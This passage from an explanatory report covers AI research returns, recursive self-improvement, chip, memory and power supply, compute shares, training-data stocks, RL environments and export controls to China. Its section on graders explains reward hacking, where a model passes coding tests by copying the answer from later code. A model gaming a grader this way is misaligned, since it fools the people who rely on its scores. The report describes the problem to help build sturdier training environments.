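Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judge this evidence inconclusive. Their preferred test, giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

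Another method uses company budgets. If a company spends its research money as effectively as possible, 1% more of an input raises research output by that input's share of spending. An earlier estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing models, so 1% more researchers would raise output by about a third of a percent. If most of the rest goes to compute, 1% more compute would raise output by about twice as much, which would make compute the binding constraint. However, this method shows only what companies believe they need, and the estimate may not cover all their research.

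### Whether AI research can accelerate without more compute

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which creates a feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models contribute more to research, and the research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

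return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale but uses different units. Ten times the compute adds about 15 ECI points, so the last term is 6.5. The condition then holds only if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

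Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The product of the three terms is then about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.6% improvement, then about 0.4%, with each later gain smaller than the last.

That conclusion depends on the uncertain rates described earlier. The table recalculates the threshold for two other assumptions:

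| Assumption about algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| It triples each year | 1.0 | 15% |
| It grows tenfold each year | 2.1 | 7% |
| It triples each year, but half its growth depends on more training compute | 0.5 | 31% |

With Ho's best guess of tenfold growth, the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

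The last row follows a suggestion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The research organisation expects data shortages to slow automated research without stopping it, but thinks dependence on training compute could plausibly prevent acceleration altogether. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, although their experiments are too small to show whether half is the right proportion.

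More capable models also bring in revenue, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model, in which acceleration is possible even if the research loop is too weak by itself. They expect the economic loop to work more slowly. Their calculation could be much more precise if AI companies published how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, but there are no public figures for spending on running models.

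## Supply figures for chips, memory, power and network parts

An AI company can turn revenue into more research only if it can get more chips, and in late 2026 new chips are slow to arrive. Factories for logic chips and memory take years to build, and the large memory makers have already sold most of their 2027 output.

### From wafer to working data centre

An accelerator does its arithmetic on logic dies, small rectangles of silicon cut from a larger wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Once its production lines are full, it can't raise output much without a new factory. Adding one takes two to four years or longer, according to Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量”* (2026), a Chinese article on the chip shortage.

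High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make about 90% of the world's DRAM. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects the industry to need at least four to five years to build enough wafer capacity.

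TSMC then packages the logic dies and the memory together using a method called CoWoS. The two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Manufacturers install the finished accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, switches and cables, and optical parts turn electrical signals into light for the longer links.

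Installation is quick by comparison. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 installation took only weeks. The two years it takes to build a gigawatt data centre overlap with the wait for chips, because developers secure land and power and start construction while the chips are on order. The total wait is therefore closer to the length of the slowest stage than to the sum of all stages.

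With lead times this long, investment decisions from several years ago limit today's supply. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI chips was already rising. Memory makers were recovering from a slump in which SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in one year.

### How to tell which stage is short

Every working accelerator needs logic, memory, packaging, network links and power, so the scarcest one limits how many accelerators developers can use. The price of the scarce part rises, its makers sell out further ahead, and the other parts pile up. Power is short if chips sit unused in storage until a building has electricity, and chips are short if data halls have power but are empty.

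The supply of a part available for AI chips also depends on who else uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A designer that wanted more logic dies could outbid phone makers for them, but packaging and HBM had few other buyers to outbid, so Epoch AI concluded that these two were the main bottlenecks that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains the method, which compares the designers' estimated use of each component with its estimated total supply.

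Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage then moved towards memory. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of what designers spent on chip components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Part of the rise in memory's share may reflect more memory per chip rather than higher prices.

Prices and order books can both mislead, because long contracts delay price increases and buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need. The rental price of chips already in use is better evidence of a general shortage, although it doesn't show which part is scarce. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Even the H100, on sale since about 2023, cost more to rent than it had a few years earlier, although chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age.

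### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. For data centres, it uses satellite images and building permits. The main series are:

| Measure | Growth per year |
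|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | 3.3-fold (doubles every 7 months) |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | 2.3-fold (doubles every 10 months) |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
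| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |

Dividing the growth in chip sales by the growth in performance per dollar shows that spending rose about 70% a year. Capital spending at the largest cloud companies grew at a matching rate, which supports the estimate. More than half of the growth in new computing power therefore came from higher spending, and the rest came from better chips.

The total stock can't keep growing faster than sales. About 20 million H100-equivalents had left the factories by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Sales growth has already slowed to 2.5-fold from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's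 next generation of chips.

The record for data centre compute rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.5 million at Colossus 2. At that rate it would reach about 5 million by January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. But Epoch's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so it may omit a larger project.

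H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### When two companies use most of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9, and Anthropic's largest campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world total is also uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to go from sale to use. About 16 million H100-equivalents were working if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

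Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but both use much of it for other things, such as choosing which posts and ads to show. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could have had 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The five best-equipped developers (the fifth is xAI) therefore probably used less than half of the world total.

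If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the world's stock growing 2.6-fold a year, as it would if chip sales kept to their recent trend:

| Years | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
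|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |

The small difference in world growth brings the limit forward by more than a year. Epoch AI calls its own version of the calculation naive. The limit would probably come well before 100%, because other developers, recommendation systems and scientific models also need chips, and Google and Meta have no reason to give up the ones they own.

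Once the two companies reach the limit, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the industry multiplied its spending by 2.7 each year, assuming chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Annual spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Progress could continue even if spending stayed constant, because the industry would still add chips each year and developers could keep finding better methods.

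### Customers and training runs compete for the same chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines whether the world has enough chips to serve users. It uses a hypothetical case in which Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, runs on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

The calculation compares arithmetic with data movement. Suppose B people use one rack of 72 GB200 chips at once, each sending a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000 in reply. The arithmetic takes 1.5 × B milliseconds. Moving data takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, of which the fixed 869 go on fetching the model from memory. The two can overlap, so

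time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The two are equal at about 870 users, and adding more doesn't increase tokens per second. After accounting for a common method of generating several tokens at a time and correcting the results against 111 real tests, Epoch AI estimates that one rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

All the GB200 and GB300 racks together could generate 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of this length, 6 billion for the 25,000-token prompts typical of programming agents, and only 500 million for 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI estimated that this supply grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and by the whole industry had been growing about tenfold a year.

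For short prompts, supply far exceeds demand. The industry processed about 5 billion tokens per second, probably including prompts. If there were eight prompt tokens for each token written, about 560 million of these were written tokens, or one thirty-sixth of the supply. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times the supply for the longest prompts.

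The estimate could be too high or too low, because it leaves out more than half of the world's computing power but assumes that none of the chips it counts are training models. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind the current demand, and developers can move simple requests to smaller models. The later finding that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year narrows the gap, although supply still grew less than half as fast as demand.

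Companies were already rationing compute when Epoch AI published this analysis in May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages because its server capacity had fallen behind demand. A company short of compute can raise prices, offer worse service, or take chips away from research and train smaller models.

Rapid growth in sales can take much of an AI company's compute budget away from research. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on inference, as Epoch AI infers from press reports of its revenue and gross margin. Inference therefore cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion. At 60 cents per dollar, inference would have cost $28 billion a year, more than the $24 billion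 annual rate at which Anthropic was reportedly spending on all its compute that quarter. Anthropic must have cut its inference costs relative to revenue to have any of that spending left for research.

### Memory

The evidence for a shortage in late 2026 is strongest for memory, because prices, order books and suppliers' forecasts all indicate one. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. JP Morgan expected DRAM prices at the end of the year to be 400% higher than in 2024.

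SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. Chey expects production to stay 20% below demand until at least 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. These executives benefit when fear of a shortage leads customers to sign long contracts, but customers are paying the higher prices. Micron has sold about three quarters of its 2027 output, although reports differ on whether this covers all its memory or only HBM. Samsung has sold almost 80% of its 2027 output, according to the investment firm KB Securities.

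Manufacturers used to meet AI demand by making less memory for phones and computers. That supply is running out, because AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, and taking all of the rest would give them only about 43% more. A Samsung executive expects HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. But making each extra gigabyte of HBM means making three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory, which AI servers also need.

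A memory shortage affects RL and serving models to customers more than pre-training, because RL and serving rely on inference. Despite the shortage, the total bandwidth of the world's HBM has been rising more than fourfold a year, partly because each new generation is faster.

### Advanced logic and network parts

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre chip capacity in early 2025 and 100% or more by the second half of the year, by postponing maintenance and running its lines harder than planned. Huxiu reports that customers have booked its newer 2-nanometre capacity until 2028, and TSMC has reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more.

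This seems to conflict with the finding that AI chips used only 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. But that figure covers TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre generations together, while the newest accelerators from Nvidia and Google both use the 3-nanometre lines. Use is also rising fast. If AI chips needed 2.5 times as many wafers each year and total capacity stayed the same, their share would go from 12% to 30% in 2026 and 75% in 2027. The real increase is slower, because newer chips get more computing power from each wafer and TSMC is expanding. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

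Chip designers with secure supplies can still grow quickly. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled over the same period.

Network switches need advanced logic wafers too, so they compete with accelerators for TSMC's capacity. There may be a separate shortage of optical parts. Coherent, a large supplier, has sold nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some customers are reserving parts for 2028, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. That shows strong demand, but it doesn't show that a lack of optical parts is holding up finished racks.

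### Power and grid connections

According to Huxiu, power was the main limit on new AI compute in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the main limit in 2026. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, but that finding covers only chip production, so powered buildings could also have been in short supply. Wei has said the real shortage is now wafers, not power.

Suitable sites are still scarce because few places have the land, large grid connection, permits and equipment a developer needs. For part of its expansion, Anthropic is using five sites with between 168 and 430 megawatts of computing equipment each, or 1.43 gigawatts in total. Because several developers are supplying the sites, Anthropic can get the capacity sooner than if it waited for one company to build everything. Scattered sites work well for serving customers and generating rollouts, but less well for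 one large pre-training run. A developer could therefore lack a single site large enough for its next model even if the industry has enough power in total.

### Finance

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts it as high as $50 billion. Even so, investors have lent nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion.

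Most of that money, $34.5 billion, is for TPUs that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI notes that the unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so the difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise. Lenders were willing to take the risk with or without that promise, which is good evidence that a lack of money isn't what is delaying the leading developers.

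Smaller companies may have more difficulty paying for construction. The Information called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in its introduction to a discussion among executives of three cloud companies. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026. Net debt at IREN, another cloud company, has risen from $216 million to $4.43 billion. The largest companies are also near the limit of what they can pay for from their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or savings, so a loss of confidence among lenders could quickly slow construction.

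### Whether orders exaggerate demand

Some of the apparent demand may not be real. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase. Many of these projects may have no customer or financing, according to TechRadar. Developers apply early and ask for more than they need because they could lose their place in the queue if they wait.

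Chip buyers also over-ordered during the shortage that followed the pandemic, because they wanted to secure supplies. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and later had too much capacity. Some current orders depend on money from the sellers. Companies that Nvidia has invested in may provide about a quarter of its revenue next year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were counting on the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He said their combined orders might not justify all the planned factories, since nobody can build data centres without limit. He also said that supply was still behind demand in the short term and that the need for compute would keep growing.

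The warning applies more to factories that will open in a few years than to the present shortage. Inflated orders can temporarily raise the price of parts, but they don't explain why companies are paying more to rent chips that already exist, or why Anthropic had to limit its customers' use. Some South Korean experts expect new memory factories to cause a glut in 2029. Fear of a glut makes manufacturers build less, which would prolong the shortage if AI companies turn out to need the chips.

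## Supply figures for text, expert work and training environments

New chips are of little use to a developer that lacks good data to train on. Forethought distinguishes three ways in which data can be short:

- Quantity is short when a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- Quality is short when the data shows the right skills at too low a level. Step-by-step solutions to hard math problems, written by experts, would help.
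- Coverage is short when a skill is missing from the data. A developer may have many finished financial models, for example, but no record of an analyst building one in Excel.

Each shortage needs its own remedy. Ten times as much web text would still contain few recordings of analysts at work.

### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much human-written text the public web contains, using figures for 2024. They started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list:

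tokens = pages × bytes of text per page / bytes per token

Google's index held an estimated 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the least certain of these numbers.

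They then adjusted this figure for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments led them to judge that developers can use only 10 to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse. But developers can also train on good text more than once, and they treated this as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. With values near the middle of both ranges, 510 trillion × 20% × 4 gives about 400 trillion tokens, which matches their estimate of the effective stock.

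With 100 times its compute, the example run needs 150 trillion tokens. That fits within the effective stock, but only about 100 trillion tokens of usable text exist before repetition, so the developer would have to go through all of it one and a half times. Experiments on repeated text suggest that this should do little harm. Collecting nearly all the good text on the indexed web would be harder. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open data sets, contains about 130 trillion tokens, or 26 trillion usable ones if the same share is usable. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, a developer would need nearly seven passes through those 26 trillion to match 150 trillion new tokens.

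### When the text runs out

The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to this trend and to a projection based on compute, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter:

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

In the median forecast, a single training run would use the whole effective stock of text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal.

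The table compares both methods with the largest data sets that developers have disclosed. The compute column starts at 5e26 FLOP, the size of the largest runs of 2025, and grows by an assumed factor of five each year.

| Year | Tokens, past trend | Tokens, from compute | Largest disclosed data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 41 trillion | 36 trillion (Alibaba's Qwen3) |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 91 trillion | 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
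| 2027 | 138 trillion | 204 trillion | |
| 2028 | 332 trillion | 456 trillion | |

Disclosed data sets were ahead of the trend in 2025 but have since stopped growing. (The table omits the 150 trillion tokens that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because Epoch AI doesn't explain the figure.) Many 2026 models used far less than DeepSeek's. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. The largest disclosed set would have to grow twelvefold to reach 400 trillion by 2028, so on this evidence the median date looks too early.

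However, the developers that publish these numbers have much less compute than the leaders, which keep their own numbers secret. Even some open models are now released without these figures. For example, NVIDIA lists the amount of training text for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as undisclosed. Outsiders can't tell how the leading companies use their extra compute. If they follow the compute column, they are training on about 90 trillion tokens this year, close to all the usable text on the indexed web, and the forecast is on schedule. They may instead have put the extra compute into RL.

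Token counts also measure human text only roughly. *Motif 3* notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) counts 15 trillion tokens of text and images together. Many totals also include repeated and machine-written text.

### What developers add to web text

Paying people to write more general text would cost far too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. But training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, and several rival companies own the text. Even using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and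 a half.

Language models can write text much more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The South Korean developer SKT used its own models and stronger open ones to write training data for A.X K2. It greatly increased the share of examples in which a model uses tools or works on a whole software project. It also recovered text from PDFs with a model that reads page images, which adds human writing that ordinary web scraping misses. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding summaries, tests, task descriptions and translations between programming languages to existing code. This helped most with small mixture-of-experts models, which need varied data.

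It is rarely clear how much of a data set is synthetic. Alibaba says Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens include synthetic text, but Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquired its data.

Expert work costs much more per word, so developers buy it for quality and coverage. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, under the name Project Mercury. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors in finance, medicine and law who design tasks, write model answers and specify how to score attempts, usually on contracts of at least three months. They believe Surge, one of the largest suppliers of such experts, earns close to $1 billion a year.

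User interactions show what people want from a model and where it fails. They have helped companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, train competitive models without the resources of a frontier developer. Google could learn from the hundreds of millions of people who use its document and spreadsheet software, though Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow this. Data from business customers is harder to use because AI companies often win those customers by promising never to train on it.

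### How developers build and check an RL environment

For an Epoch AI article published in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of computer code. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt. One copied spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment usually has only one.

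Developers can make coding tasks from the public history of software projects. Kourabi and Patel explain the method used for SWE-rebench, a public collection:

1. Software collects 450,000 changes that programmers made to 30,000 projects. It keeps those that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests.
2. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
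3. The software runs the tests on the code before and after the programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix and all of those must pass after it, without breaking any test that passed earlier.

Filtering left 21,336 tasks, from fewer than 5% of the code changes. Developers can create more by having a model plant bugs in working code and keeping the bugs that make an existing test fail. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

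A task also has to suit the model's current ability. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second person should try to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve, although they can keep using the same environments.

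### When the grader rewards the wrong behaviour

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, a model can copy the fix if the project's files contain later versions of the code.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass the tests, but one repaired the bug and three copied the answer. The grader gives all four the same score, so each has the same advantage of 1.5, and three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to copying. Copying then becomes more common in the next round, which increases its share further, so training with more compute only strengthens the wrong behaviour.

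Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a training environment. Builders usually have to go through many rounds of letting models attack a task, finding the loophole and revising the grader. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it was still a top concern.

A grader can also be accurate but too narrow. Unit tests, for example, check whether code works but not whether it is well designed. One researcher complained that many builders use AI to copy websites quickly and leave so many bugs that training on the copies is useless.

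### Prices, spending and numbers of tasks

Most contracts are secret, so the available prices come largely from sellers, unnamed buyers and analysts:

| Purchase | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several unnamed sellers and buyers, in Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, without a named source |
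| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One unnamed interviewee, in Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price | Two unnamed sellers, in Barber and Denain |

Sellers argue that developers should pay more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute that each task would soon use. They work at Mechanize, which builds and sells RL environments. They assumed 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, and five training runs that reuse the task:

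64 × 0.5 × $15 × 5 = $2,400

A developer that spends $2,400 of compute on a task would be unwise to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model little. An August 2025 forecast was that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The logic is sound if good tasks and compute are complements, but the $2,400 is uncertain. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, which was probably more than the output cost to produce. If a rollout costs $1 instead of $7.50, the total falls to $320. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard about early in 2026 were also below the prediction.

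Automatic generation is far cheaper. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a project called AutoEnv, in which coding agents wrote new environments for about $4 each. At that price, developers can generate large numbers of environments, but these may not teach as much as expert-built ones or resist reward hacking as well.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, at least 20 times as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub. That is still small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

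So money is probably not what keeps leading developers from training on more good tasks. Sellers and buyers both told Barber and Denain that the hard part of expanding was managing experts and checking their work. For instance, contractors may hand in answers written by a language model. One founder said only the difficulty of making enough good tasks held back the company's revenue. Sellers benefit from describing good tasks as scarce, but buyers gave similar accounts, which makes the claim more credible.

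### Would data shortages stop automated research from accelerating?

Forethought expects that if AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, data shortages will slow progress, probably by less than a factor of two, but won't stop it from accelerating.

The argument is that such an acceleration would come from algorithmic progress, which reduces the need for data as well as compute, so it would not depend on ever larger data sets. Researchers need more compute to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same text. Millidge and others argue, however, that much of the measured algorithmic progress has really come from better data. Forethought accepts that this is plausible, which leaves the question of where even better data would come from.

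So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts and building tasks from existing software. These methods all rely on human skill, so they become less useful near what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that people can easily provide. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or setting themselves harder tasks. This would take more work and compute, but it should be possible, because it's often easier to write a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. RL already produces some solutions above human level.

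Forethought argues that this extra work would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But this assumes the multiplier stays constant. If it grew by half with each step, the three advances would take about 18 months each and progress would stop accelerating. That could happen if answers became harder to check as they went further beyond human knowledge. Data in some fields is already close to the ceiling, though, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

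New methods also create a shortage of training data. Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no such material. AI systems could then become worse at research just after a breakthrough, because they would have less training data on the new method than on the old one. They could write their own tutorials and example code, but they need many varied examples to learn anything well, and a few papers would not be enough. Forethought calls this problem a paradigm tax. Companies could avoid it by ignoring promising new methods, but that would also slow progress.

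The solution is more sample-efficient learning, which means learning as much from fewer examples. Humans show that it's possible, and AI systems would have strong reasons to look for it. If they succeeded, the paradigm tax would shrink, and they could also learn other jobs quickly. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience.

Forethought expects a learning method developed on computer tasks to work on other jobs. The method that trained AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Companies could still refuse to share recordings of their work, since the recordings may contain what gives them an advantage over competitors.

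This part of the argument depends on a method that nobody has invented yet. Forethought admits that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. The known techniques, such as Kim and colleagues' ensembles, also use a lot of compute. If the number of chips barely grows during an acceleration, using more compute to make up for scarce data would only shift the shortage from data to compute.

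Weak generalisation from RL is a more immediate problem, because it could keep the acceleration from starting. If training on one kind of task does little for others, a developer has to build environments for most of the work that AI researchers do. It's fairly easy to score whether a program runs faster, but much harder to score whether someone chose a promising idea or understood a confusing result, which may take months of experiments to find out.

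The evidence so far gives reason for concern about how well RL generalises. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer well to other abilities. Some of Khatri and colleagues' runs stopped improving on outside tests, and DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different fields. But these results come from particular training recipes, and training on a wider range of tasks might generalise better. Forethought itself says that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well RL generalises as developers scale it up and how hard it is to collect data on research work.

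## Developers with less compute: the evidence from export controls

Chinese developers offer a rough test of how much a shortage of chips slows progress. They have skilled researchers and can use much the same public text and published methods as American companies, but US export controls limit the chips they can buy. If compute limits progress, they should fall behind.

### Which chips Chinese companies could get

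The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia could still sell fast chips to China if their links were slow enough, so it designed the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, with slower links. In October 2023 the US dropped the link-speed test and based the limits mainly on arithmetic speed, which ruled out the H800 too.

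President Trump partly reversed this policy in December 2025, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* recounts. From January 2026, US officials considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 case by case and capped shipments to China at half the number sold to US customers. The US approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But US policy explains only part of the shortage, because China's government also held back imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. By November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so those chips had about a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

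The US still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but Chinese companies could use them in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the US issued a rule against this. Large data centres abroad that want Nvidia chips must now certify that they don't serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. A day after the rule was issued, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and gave no reason.

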